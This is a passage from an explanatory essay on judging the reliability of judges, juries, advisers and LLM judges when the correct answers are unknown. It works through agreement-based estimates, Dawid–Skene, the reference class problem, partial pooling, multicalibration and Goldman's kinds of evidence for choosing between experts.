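Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives x₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So x₁ = 0.8, which gives x₂ = 0.6 and x₃ = 0.4. The accuracies are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the principal has found them without knowing the correct answer to any case.

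However, x₁ could also be −0.8. The accuracies would then be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the judges would agree just as often, since two judges who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question also agree. Collecting more verdicts cannot settle which solution is true. The principal has to assume that the judges mostly beat chance, or know that one of them does, since anyone who agrees with that judge more than half the time must beat chance too.

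The calculation is also sensitive to luck. With 100 cases, an agreement rate of 0.62 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If judges 2 and 3 had agreed on 57 cases instead of 62, and the other two rates were unchanged, the formula would put judge 1's accuracy at 102%.

Shared mistakes are worse, because more data doesn't remove them. Three identical copies of a mediocre language model would agree on every case, and the formula would give each a perfect score. There is considerable evidence that real judges' errors are correlated, so a principal should usually assume that reliability estimates based on agreement are too high.

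### What one vote reveals about competence

Even a single vote contains some information about the voters. This resolves an odd consequence of Condorcet's premises, which List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, examines. Suppose one jury votes 12 to 0 for guilt and another votes 507 to 493. Which verdict is more likely to be correct? If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and jurors are equally good at recognising both, the probability that the majority is right is

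pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

where *m* is the margin between the two sides. The size of the jury drops out, because each vote for guilt cancels one for innocence. The margin is 12 in the first jury and 14 in the second, so the second verdict is more likely to be right. At a competence of 0.6, the figures are 99.2% and 99.7%.

Most people would trust the unanimous twelve more, with good reason. The formula treats competence as known. If it isn't, a split of 507 to 493 suggests that these jurors could barely tell guilt from innocence in this case.

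Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, build this reasoning into the model. They start with a uniform prior over competences from 0.5 to 1 and let the vote update it. Suppose ten jurors vote unanimously for guilt. For a given competence *q*, the probability of that vote is q¹⁰ if the defendant is guilty and (1 − q)¹⁰ if not. Averaging both over the prior gives

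P(guilty) = ∫ q¹⁰ dq ÷ (∫ q¹⁰ dq + ∫ (1 − q)¹⁰ dq) = 1 − (1/2)¹¹ ≈ 0.9995

where all the integrals run from 0.5 to 1. For a jury of 100 that votes 56 to 44, the same method gives only 0.88, although the margin is larger (12 against 10). If the verdicts are right, the estimated competence of the jurors is about 92% in the small jury and 57% in the large one.

Romeijn and Atkinson also show that if the margin stays the same while the jury grows without limit, the probability that the majority is right falls to one half. If the majority's *share* of the vote stays the same, the probability rises to 1, as Condorcet would have expected.

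This seems the right way to read a vote by strangers, but "competence" here means how well these jurors could judge this case. Even mediocre jurors would vote unanimously in an easy case, so one vote is weak evidence of how they would do on the next. The result also depends heavily on the jurors voting independently. Romeijn and Atkinson accept that unanimity in a small jury may come from "mindless groupthink", and suggest that a principal who suspects this should start with a prior concentrated near one half.

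### Voting records without known answers

A record of many votes is much more informative because it shows who tends to agree with whom. The obvious way to use it is to score each judge by how often they agree with the majority, but the majority is sometimes wrong, and judges who were right then lose credit.

To improve on this, Baharad and colleagues start with a guess at each voter's accuracy and use it to calculate the probability that each answer is right. They then re-estimate each voter's accuracy as the average probability that the voter's answers were right, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing.

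Their example has five voters and ten issues. The table lists how many issues each voter got right, which the procedure doesn't use, alongside the procedure's estimates.

| Voter | Issues right | Agreement with the majority | Estimate after one update | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| B | 6 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| C | 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| D | 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
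| E | 10 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Simple majority voting gets six of the ten issues right. Voter E, who was right every time, agrees with the majority on only those six, and so starts with a lower score than A, who was right half the time. Weighting the votes by these first scores still gives the wrong answer on the other four issues, but on three of them the correct answer gets a probability of 39%. This partial credit is enough to raise E's estimate and lower A's and D's, and the new weights give the right answer on those three issues. After more rounds, all ten answers are right. By then D has a negative weight, so on the one issue where all five voters agree, D's support slightly lowers the probability that their answer is right.

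Baharad and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulated trials for each of several set-ups. They drew voters' accuracies evenly from 0 to 1, so that many voters were worse than chance, and required only that a unanimous vote be more likely right than wrong. With many voters and 100 issues, simple majority voting was right about 69% of the time. Weighting voters by their agreement with the majority raised this to about 90%, and the full procedure raised it to 94%. With only 10 issues, the two weighted methods were right about 81% and 84% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from the simpler weighting, which a principal could do in a spreadsheet.

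Most of the remaining errors occurred in trials where the procedure found the mirror-image solution and got every issue wrong. The same ambiguity arises with three judges, and the assumption that excludes it was very weak in these simulations. When the researchers instead drew accuracies from 0.1 to 1, the procedure was almost perfectly accurate with 500 voters and enough issues.

The simulations show that the method works when its assumptions hold. Each simulated voter had a fixed accuracy across all issues and made errors independently of the others. On real committees, members' accuracy may vary from issue to issue, and their errors may be correlated.

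### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Baharad and colleagues give each voter a single accuracy, which does not separate sensitivity from specificity. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already shown how to estimate the two separately. They were concerned with patient records, where clinicians make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* describes a typical use, in which several anaesthetists rate the health of the same patients.

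For yes-or-no cases, the algorithm estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity, the base rate, and the probability that each case is positive. It works as follows:

1. Give each case a starting probability of being positive, such as the share of judges who called it positive.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractions of a case. The base rate is their average. A judge's sensitivity is the total probability of the cases the judge called positive, divided by the total for all cases. Specificity is the same calculation for the negative cases.
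3. Use these rates and Bayes' theorem to recalculate the probability that each case is positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that after a few rounds the base rate is 20% and the estimates for three judges are these:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Verdict on the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Positive |
| Judge 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Positive |
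| Judge 3 | 0.60 | 0.95 | Negative |

If the case is positive, these verdicts have probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, which multiplied by the base rate gives 0.0504. If it is negative, the corresponding product is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0152. The probability that the case is positive is therefore 0.0504/(0.0504 + 0.0152), or 77%. In the next round, judge 3's verdict counts as 0.77 of a missed positive and 0.23 of a correct negative.

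The multiplication is valid only if the judges are conditionally independent. Under that assumption, *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that a version of the algorithm recovers the true answers with an error rate that shrinks exponentially, and estimates the judges' abilities accurately.

As before, the principal must rule out the solution in which everyone is usually wrong. Starting from the share of positive votes favours the solution in which the judges are mostly right. *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining LLM judges' verdicts without reference answers, describes a version that starts each judge with a random sensitivity and specificity between 50% and 100%.

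Estimating error rates from agreement also requires at least three judges. Two judges can produce four combinations of verdicts on a yes-or-no case, so their record gives three independent frequencies. But there are five unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the base rate. Three judges give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the algorithm to two LLM classifiers that sorted code comments by the kind of task and the kind of AI contribution. It uses 400 human labels to set the starting values and adds a prior that favours accurate classifiers. Many different sets of error rates would fit the verdicts of only two classifiers equally well, so the estimates depend heavily on the human labels and the prior. This makes the method closer to testing the classifiers on known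 answers than it looks.

The algorithm's output comes entirely from the annotators' labels, but people sometimes treat it as ground truth. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video snippets labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, uses this output as its "ground truth" labels. If most annotators mistook quiet concentration for boredom, those labels would be wrong, and the algorithm would give a low accuracy to the few who saw the difference.

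### How accurate are juries?

*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) used agreement between judges and juries to estimate how often American juries are right. The data came from a National Center for State Courts study of criminal trials in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2000 and 2001. In 290 trials where the jury reached a verdict, the trial judge also reported the verdict they would have given.

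| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge would acquit | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Trial judge would convict | 17.6% | 64.1% |

They agreed in 77% of cases, but both convicted so often that they would have agreed in 62% of cases by chance.

With only two verdicts per case, Spencer needed a further assumption. If the trial judge and jury are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the agreement identity becomes 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)². The unrounded agreement rate of 0.769 then gives an accuracy of 87%. Spencer sets aside the other solution, 13%. The same calculation gives 89% for a 1950s study in which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel collected similar data on more than 3,500 trials.

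Spencer argues that these estimates are probably too high. The trial judge and the jury hear the same witnesses, so they will sometimes make the same mistake, which raises agreement without raising accuracy. Trial judges are also more experienced and may see evidence that the jury doesn't. If judges are 10 percentage points more accurate than juries, the estimate for juries in the newer study falls to 82%.

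The weak point is the assumption that trial judges are at least as accurate as juries. If juries were 10 points more accurate than judges, their accuracy would be 92%. So if shared errors push agreement up, the 87% is an upper limit on the accuracy of whichever is less accurate. Judges or juries would then still get at least about one verdict in eight wrong in these trials.

Spencer also fitted a more elaborate model, similar in spirit to Dawid and Skene's, which treats the defendant's actual guilt as an unobserved variable. It uses two extra pieces of information, the trial judge's and the jurors' ratings of how strong the evidence was. His preferred version gives these estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

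| | Jury | Trial judge |
|---|---|---|
| Convicts a defendant who is not guilty | 25% (7) | 37% (9) |
| Acquits a defendant who is guilty | 14% (3) | 2% (2) |
| Overall accuracy | 83% (3) | 88% (4) |

It also estimates that 28% of the defendants were not guilty and that 10% of those whom juries convicted were innocent. Juries were more likely to err when the defendant was innocent, but they made more wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions because most defendants were guilty.

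These more detailed figures deserve less confidence than the ceiling. The model assumes that the trial judge's errors are independent of the jury's, given guilt and the ratings of the evidence. False but persuasive testimony that misled both would violate this assumption. The model's unobserved variable also may not be guilt. If the trial judge and jury both acquit a guilty defendant because the prosecution's evidence is weak, the model may classify the defendant as innocent. Spencer warns against applying any of the results to other courts, because the four places were not a representative sample. Los Angeles and Washington, for example, were included because their juries often failed to reach a verdict.

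### How consistent are individual judges?

Spencer's method gives an average for juries in general. To compare individual judges, Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, used refugee appeals to the Federal Court of Canada. Claimants whom the immigration board has rejected can appeal to this court in two stages. One judge reads the papers and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, the case goes to a full hearing, usually before a different judge. The court assigns cases more or less at random at both stages. Judges approved 14% of claimants at the first stage and 44% of those who reached the second.

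Approval rates alone can't distinguish a careful judge from one who picks the same number of claimants at random. Suppose two first-round judges, A and B, each approve 15% of claimants. Because cases are assigned randomly, both judges see similar ones. If second-round judges then approve 48% of A's choices but only 38% of B's, A was better at picking cases that other judges would find strong. Norris found roughly this range among judges who approved about 15%.

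His full model gives each case a strength and each judge a threshold and a spread of errors. A judge approves a case if they perceive its strength to be above their threshold. The threshold measures severity and the spread measures inconsistency. For the median first-round judge, the spread of errors was slightly larger than the spread of case strength.

Norris estimates that two first-round judges who approve the same share of claimants would disagree on 13.2% of cases. This rate is low partly because both judges reject most claimants. An equally severe colleague would reject 57.6% of the claimants one judge approves. A colleague who approved 14% of cases by lottery would reject 86% of them, so the judges are better than random, but not by a reassuring amount. The 57.6% assumes that two judges' errors on the same case are unrelated. Without that assumption, Norris can say only that the figure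 is at least 15.2%.

Norris concludes that most of the inconsistency comes from judges misperceiving the strength of cases, so that the same judge might decide a case differently on another reading. If the disagreement reflected different views of the law, judges with similar views should agree unusually often, and he found no significant sign of such pairs. Judges became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year. Those appointed after a 1988 reform, which made it harder for governments to appoint unqualified supporters, were also more consistent.

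Spencer estimates accuracy, but only by making strong assumptions about shared errors. Norris estimates only consistency, meaning how closely a judge's decisions follow the strength of a case as judges in general see it. His estimates correlated strongly with refugee lawyers' opinions of the judges' ability, which is some reason to think that the more consistent judges were also better. But if nearly every judge on the court gave too little weight to medical evidence of torture, claims that relied on it would count as weak in Norris's model, and a judge who took that evidence seriously would look inconsistent.

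## The view that every record depends on a choice of reference class

Testing a judge on known answers gives a success rate, and comparing it with other judges gives an estimated success rate. Each rate is for a particular set of cases. Some people therefore think "the judge's reliability" is incomplete, like "the distance to Paris", until someone specifies the cases.

Suppose a company relies on a legal adviser to predict whether it would win each dispute in court. The adviser's record, with 95% confidence intervals, is as follows.

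| Disputes | Right | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| Patents | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Chemical patents | 3 of 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |

The next dispute is about a chemical patent. The company could call the adviser 90%, 60% or 100% reliable, and could defend each figure with a correct count.

Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the first two figures. An adviser who was right about 90% of patents would get 12 or fewer out of 20 right only about once in 2,400 tries, so the 90% is almost certainly too high for patents in general. The 100% is much less reliable, because an adviser who was right about 60% of chemical patents would still get three out of three more than a fifth of the time.

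### Venn and Reichenbach

The English logician John Venn described the problem in 1866. Any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each with its own frequency. One of Venn's examples is John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose the island harms nine in ten English residents but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, and they suggest opposite advice.

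Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, proposed in 1949 that one should use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Franklin, *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, 2010). Sensible insurers do roughly this, but the rule has several defects.

Applying the word "reliable" requires choosing a minimum number of cases, and the adviser's estimated reliability on the new dispute depends on that choice. If the minimum is three, the estimate is 100%. If it is ten, the estimate is 60%, and if it is fifty, 90%. A single case can also change the estimate sharply. A company that required 20 cases would have used about 90% until the twentieth patent dispute and 60% from then on, although one more case added very little evidence.

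The rule also permits pointless narrowing, for example to opinions on chemical patents that the adviser gave on a Tuesday. Franklin amends it to forbid splitting a class by an irrelevant attribute. The philosopher Wesley Salmon went further and asked for a class so uniform that no further division would change the rate. But as Roth and Tolbert point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), nobody can verify that condition with finite data, because it covers every possible division. Using everything known about a case leaves a class with one member, as Cheng notes in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009), and a class of one supports no statistics.

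The rule gives no answer when classes overlap and neither contains the other. Franklin also discusses a harder version of the example about the rich Texan, in which 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. Nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. Reichenbach thought that in such cases one should draw no conclusion and collect data on the overlap. Franklin says the problem is unsolved.

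It has an answer if we add an assumption. Suppose that among millionaires, being Texan makes someone neither more nor less likely to be a philosopher, and that the same holds among everyone else. This is conditional independence again, applied to attributes instead of judges. Then

odds given both = (odds given Texan × odds given philosopher) ÷ odds in the whole population

The first two odds, 99 and 1/99, cancel. If half the population are millionaires, Jones has an even chance of being one. If only 1% are, the chance is 99%, because philosophers are then as likely to be millionaires as anyone else, and learning that Jones is a philosopher changes nothing. So even with the assumption, we need the base rate of millionaires as well as the two rates in the puzzle.

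Sometimes the counts determine an answer that the rates leave open. Roth and Tolbert retell a story about a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he sneaked in seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the reference class, and Roth and Tolbert treat the question as open. But nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, and only ten people paid, so one of them must belong to both groups. Only Alfred does, so he paid.

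### Does another account of probability avoid the problem?

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects other accounts of probability as well as the one that treats probabilities as frequencies. Accounts that treat a probability as a degree of belief, or as a physical tendency, seem to have no need for classes, but in his view they have their own versions of the problem.

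| Account | What a probability is | The choice that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The share of a class that has some property | Which class |
| Classical | The share of equally possible outcomes | How to divide up the outcomes |
| Logical | How strongly some evidence supports a claim | Which evidence, in what vocabulary |
| Propensity | The tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce a result | Which features define the set-up |
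| Subjective | A person's degree of belief | Which frequencies should guide the belief |

On the classical account, for example, the probability that the adviser's next opinion is right is one half if the equally possible outcomes are "right" and "wrong", but one third if they are "right", "too optimistic" and "too pessimistic". On the propensity account, the adviser has some tendency to be right in a given set-up, but someone must still choose whether to describe that set-up as "advising on a dispute" or "advising on a chemical patent".

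The strictest subjectivists avoid the reference class problem because they ask only that a person's beliefs obey the rules of probability. A company may therefore assign a probability of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.12 to the adviser being right. Hájek replies that an account this permissive no longer explains why probability should guide anyone's decisions. Subjectivists who add that beliefs should follow known frequencies still have to say which frequencies.

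Devanesan (2023) makes a related objection about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had suggested interpreting the probabilities that doctors apply to individual patients as degrees of belief. Devanesan answers that this misses the real difficulty of deciding what objective considerations the belief should rest on.

Hájek's own way out begins with conditional probability. Textbooks usually start from plain probabilities and define the probability of A given B as

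P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek treats conditional probability as more basic than unconditional probability. On this account, there is one probability that the adviser is right given that the case is a dispute, another given that it is a patent dispute, and so on. These can differ without contradicting one another, and nobody should ask for an unconditional probability that the adviser is right.

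This seems correct, and it removes any suspicion that the adviser's record is incoherent. But the company still needs one number to decide how much to rely on the next opinion. Hájek accepts that this practical problem remains. Ideally, the company would condition on everything it knows, but it has no frequencies for a class that narrow.

### Choosing a class by model selection

Lawyers often face the practical problem. Cheng describes a woman who developed cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. To make her risk before the spill look small, she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes and compares her with smokers. Both classes are reasonable, so common sense won't help a jury much in choosing between them.

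Cheng's solution is to treat a choice of class as a choice of statistical model. A model with too few adjustable numbers misses real patterns, while one with too many *overfits*, meaning it treats random noise in the data as a pattern and so predicts new cases badly. Classes that are too broad or too narrow have these same faults, respectively. Statisticians already have formulas for weighing fit against complexity, and Cheng would let courts use them.

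The formula he recommends, according to Franklin, is the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) or something like it:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here *k* is the number of rates the model estimates, and *L* is the probability it assigns to the actual record at the best-fitting rates. AIC selects the model with the lowest value. Adding rates always improves the fit to old data, even if they only fit chance variation. In large samples, the fit to old data (ln L) exceeds the expected fit to the same amount of new data by about 1 for each rate, and the term 2k corrects for this.

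The adviser's record is a good test case. The first model uses a single rate for all disputes, the second uses a separate rate for patents, and the third also separates chemical patents from other patents. The last column shows the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), a common alternative that replaces 2k with k × ln n, where *n* is the number of cases.

| Model | k | ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
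| One rate | 1 | −325.1 | 652.2 | 657.1 |
| Patents separate | 2 | −318.7 | 641.3 | 651.1 |
| Chemical patents separate too | 3 | −316.9 | 639.9 | 654.6 |

Both criteria reject the single rate. But AIC is lowest for the third model, in which the adviser is never wrong about chemical patents, and BIC is lowest for the second, in which the adviser is right about them 60% of the time. BIC's result also depends on which disputes the company counts, so the company still has to choose a reference class before using the formula. If it analyses only the 20 patent disputes, the penalty for each extra rate is 3.0 instead of 6.9, and BIC is also lowest for the model that separates the chemical patents.

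Cross-validation, which Franklin discusses as another way to prevent overfitting, does no better here. It leaves out one case at a time and checks how well the rest predict it. Any two of the chemical verdicts predict the third perfectly, because all three were right. The main problem is that three cases are far too few for the large-sample approximation AIC relies on. With a few hundred cases in each class, these methods would usually give the same answer about any difference large enough to matter.

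Searching through possible reference classes makes the problem worse. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that such model-selection criteria cannot correct for overfitting if people build their models after looking at the data, or consider many models without a positive reason for each. The adviser was right in 12 patent disputes, which can form 220 different sets of three. A lawyer who wants a perfect record needs only to find a feature that the disputes in one of those sets share and the other disputes lack. "Chemical patents" is a more defensible class, provided the company had the category before it saw the results.

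Cheng claims only to have solved the problem for courts. Nobody knows how to find the best class, but a court only has to decide which side's proposed class is better. That defence is fair for a trial with two competent lawyers, though whether a court should decide a case on such a rate at all is a separate question. A company or an editor, however, usually has no opponent to propose the class that would embarrass them.

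### Choosing by relevance

Franklin thinks a simpler branch of statistics, *feature selection*, fits the problem better. A feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome and isn't redundant given the other features. The right class is then the set of past cases that share all the new case's relevant features.

Franklin's main example is Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler caught at Kennedy Airport in New York. His sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier, undetected trips, and the court estimated this from the average amount found on Nigerian smugglers at that airport in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody thought toll collectors were the right comparison. Franklin accepts such background knowledge as a reason for choosing a class, as long as the other side can challenge it.

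A feature can also correlate with the outcome and still be the wrong one to use. Roth and Tolbert recount how a woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, who was a member, and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few members were, but every attendant wore a uniform and he did not. Once she could see his clothes, his race gave no further evidence about whether he worked there.

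Relevance is probably the best place for a principal to start. The company has good reason to expect patents to differ from other disputes, and perhaps some reason to expect chemical patents to differ from mechanical ones. But this method still leads to a class of three cases. Franklin says that when the ideal class is too small, the wider classes remain informative, but there is no agreed way to combine them. Sorting opinions by how the adviser reached them raises a similar difficulty in choosing a class, which philosophers call the generality problem.

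### Partial pooling

Statisticians often respond by refusing to pick one class. With *partial pooling*, they estimate the rate for a small class by combining its own record with the rate of a larger class that contains it. If the judge was right in *k* of *n* cases in the small class, and the rate in the larger class is *r*, the estimate is

(k + m × r) / (n + m)

where *m* is the number of cases that the larger class's rate is worth. This is the same calculation as for the editor who counted general experience with referees as 20 cases, except that the prior now comes from the judge's own record.

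With *m* = 20, the company starts patents at the overall rate of 90%, which counts as 18 right out of 20. Adding the actual record of 12 out of 20 gives 30/40, or 75%. Chemical patents then start at 75%, or 15 out of 20, and adding 3 out of 3 gives 18/23, or 78%. The three successes raise the estimate slightly, which is about right for so few cases.

The choice of *m* matters more for patents than for chemical patents:

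| m | Patents | Chemical patents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 79% |
| 20 | 75% | 78% |
| 100 | 85% | 85% |

A small *m* lowers the starting point for chemical patents but gives the three successes more weight, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the true rates for different kinds of dispute follow a beta distribution (the usual model) with mean *r*, their standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)/(m + 1)). For *r* = 90% and *m* = 20, this is about 6.5 percentage points. A company with records for tax, employment and contract disputes can estimate how much the adviser's true rates vary between them and choose *m* to match, rather than guessing it.

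This quick version counts some cases twice, because the three chemical patents are also among the 20 patents. Removing each smaller class from the larger one before pooling gives 73% for the other patents and 77% for chemical patents, so the error is small here.

Pooling avoids the sudden jumps of Reichenbach's rule, and it is the most useful of these methods for a principal with a short record. But someone must still decide which larger class the small one belongs to. Suppose the adviser has also handled 60 chemistry disputes of every kind and was right in 57. If the company classifies chemical patent disputes under chemistry rather than patents, the same calculation gives 95% instead of 78%. The odds formula for the Texan philosopher would use both classes. With 60% for patents, 95% for chemistry and 90% overall, it gives 76%. That estimate is valid only if the two features are conditionally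 independent, and three cases are too few to test that.

### The problem at scale

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem is much easier for a model that makes many predictions than for a single case, even though each prediction may rest on an arbitrary choice of class. They reason that when two models disagree about many cases, we have a way to find out which is wrong.

Suppose a firm that finances lawsuits has thousands of advisers' opinions on file, along with how each case ended, and wants to predict the probability that a new opinion is right. It can test a prediction model by choosing a class of cases and comparing the model's average prediction for that class with the share of opinions in it that were right. A model that passes this test, within a tolerance ε, for every class on a list is *multicalibrated* for that list. The classes may overlap, so the firm can require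 accurate averages for patent cases and for chemistry cases at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that multicalibration is always achievable. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, but it also grows as the rarest class gets rarer.

Two models could both pass and still disagree about many individual cases. For this situation Roth and Tolbert use an algorithm called Reconcile, which works as follows:

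1. Find the cases where the two models' predictions differ by more than ε. If these are less than a share ε of all cases, stop.
2. Divide them into those where the first model gives the higher probability and those where the second does. Keep the larger group, which contains at least ε/2 of all cases.
3. Compare each model's average prediction in this group with what actually happened. The two averages are more than ε apart, so at least one of them is wrong by more than ε/2.
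4. Shift that model's predictions for the group so that their average is correct, and go back to step 1.

Suppose the group contains 10% of all cases, and 71% of the opinions in it were right. The first model's predictions for this group average 90%, and the second's average 70%. Lowering the first model's predictions for the group by 19 points, so that they average 71%, reduces its Brier score over all cases (counting only one of the two outcomes) by 0.1 × 0.19², or about 0.0036.

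Every correction lowers a Brier score by at least (ε/2) × (ε/2)² = ε³/8. Since Brier scores can't fall below zero, the process must end. At the end, the two models differ by more than ε on at most a fraction ε of cases, and neither is less accurate than before. With enough data, the guarantee holds at whatever confidence level the user chooses, and it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are.

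For ε = 0.05, 95% confidence and models that start with Brier scores of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that the procedure needs about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases. These figures leave out constant factors. With the ε³/8 above, two such models could need as many as 12,800 rounds. A computer can easily run that many, but cases with known answers are harder to get.

The result is an advance for a hospital or an insurer, since it means that large, lasting disagreement between models is a sign that work on them is unfinished. It helps the company with the chemical patent much less. Roth and Tolbert say that the problem for an individual case remains. The guarantee also exempts 5% of cases, and chemical patents are only 0.3% of the adviser's record, so the two models could disagree about every one of them. By the same formula, reducing ε to 0.003 would take about 640 million cases. Putting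 chemical patents on the list of classes from the start would take fewer cases, but the firm would then need a good number of chemical patents.

Agreement between the models doesn't show that they are right, either. If both predict 75% for every patent dispute, but advisers are right in 90% of chemical patent disputes and 60% of the others, Reconcile finds no disagreement and stops at once. To find the error, someone has to think of testing chemical patents separately.

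### Success rates by task at OpenAI

The AI company OpenAI has published rates that show the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how AI agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often the agents finished a task without human help:

| Tasks | Period | Success rate |
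|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run acts as a judge, since it has to decide whether something has gone wrong. A researcher deciding whether to trust an agent that writes code faces the same choice of reference class, even though that agent is not acting as a judge.

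The 46% covers tasks of a certain length in one month, while the 79% and 25% cover kinds of task over eleven weeks, apparently of any length, so they are not parts of the 46%. A researcher with a three-hour job writing serving code therefore has two rates, 46% and 25%, from overlapping classes. The odds formula also requires the success rate for all tasks. If that were 40%, the formula would give 30% for this job, and if it were 50%, the formula would give 22%. On either assumption, the kind of task is a much better guide than its length, and the researcher should plan to check the code carefully.

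The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks has also changed, so the apparent doubling in ability may simply reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose they delegated only monitoring and serving code, and the agents' success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI could remove this effect by applying each month's success rates to the same mix of tasks. Correcting for researchers who learned to pick the easier jobs within each kind would be harder.

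## The view that a record needs an account of how the judge decides

Suppose much of the legal adviser's 90% success rate came from a senior partner who read every draft opinion and corrected the bad ones, and that partner has just retired. The record still shows 900 right out of 1,000, and the next dispute may be just like the earlier ones, but the company now has much less reason to expect the adviser to be right. Some people conclude that a success rate applies to a new case only if whatever produced the earlier successes is still present. To know whether it is, a principal needs some account of how the judge reaches its verdicts.

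"Opinions the partner had read" is another reference class, but the company would think of using it only if it knew how the adviser worked.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Principals often know too little about a field to follow an expert's reasoning. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree.

| Evidence | Main weakness |
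|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A polished debater may know less than a hesitant one |
| Agreement from other experts | The others may be copying |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | The appraisers may be unreliable |
| The experts' interests and biases | A whole field may share a bias |
| The experts' track records | The novice can seldom obtain them |

Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but they can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman counts this as an indirect sign of expertise. Agreement is harder to interpret. If Ann thinks a painting is genuine and Bob agrees, his agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with Ann when she is right than when she is wrong. A disciple who always repeats her opinion adds nothing, however reliable she is. On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of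 research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. (Companies may also have sponsored the more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap.)

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can use them even in a field they know nothing about, because a statement they can't assess at one time may be obvious at another. In his example, ordinary people today can only guess whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the mechanic has left. If a person gets such things right again and again, novices can infer that this person has some special information and a method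 for using it, without knowing what the method is.

This inference is strongest when there are many possible answers. Suppose a skilled mechanic would name the faulty part 90% of the time. If there are 1,000 parts, a correct answer is 900 times as likely from a skilled mechanic as from someone guessing at random. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question is only 1.8 times as likely, so about 12 in a row would be needed to give as much evidence. In practice, unskilled judges seldom guess at random, and a mechanic who always blames the battery will often be right.

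Goldman admits that novices can rarely look up a track record, and that jurors have no chance to. But a few verified experts can support trust in many others, because people they trained have probably learned the same methods. Trusting the trainees this way means applying the success rate of people who have a record to people who have none, which is reasonable only if the trainees work in the same way. A company makes a similar assumption if it replaces its LLM judge with a newer version and relies on the old version's test scores.

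### The generality problem

If the same process has to operate in the new case, the principal must know which process that is. Philosophers have debated this mainly in connection with *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Goldman proposed an influential version in 1979.

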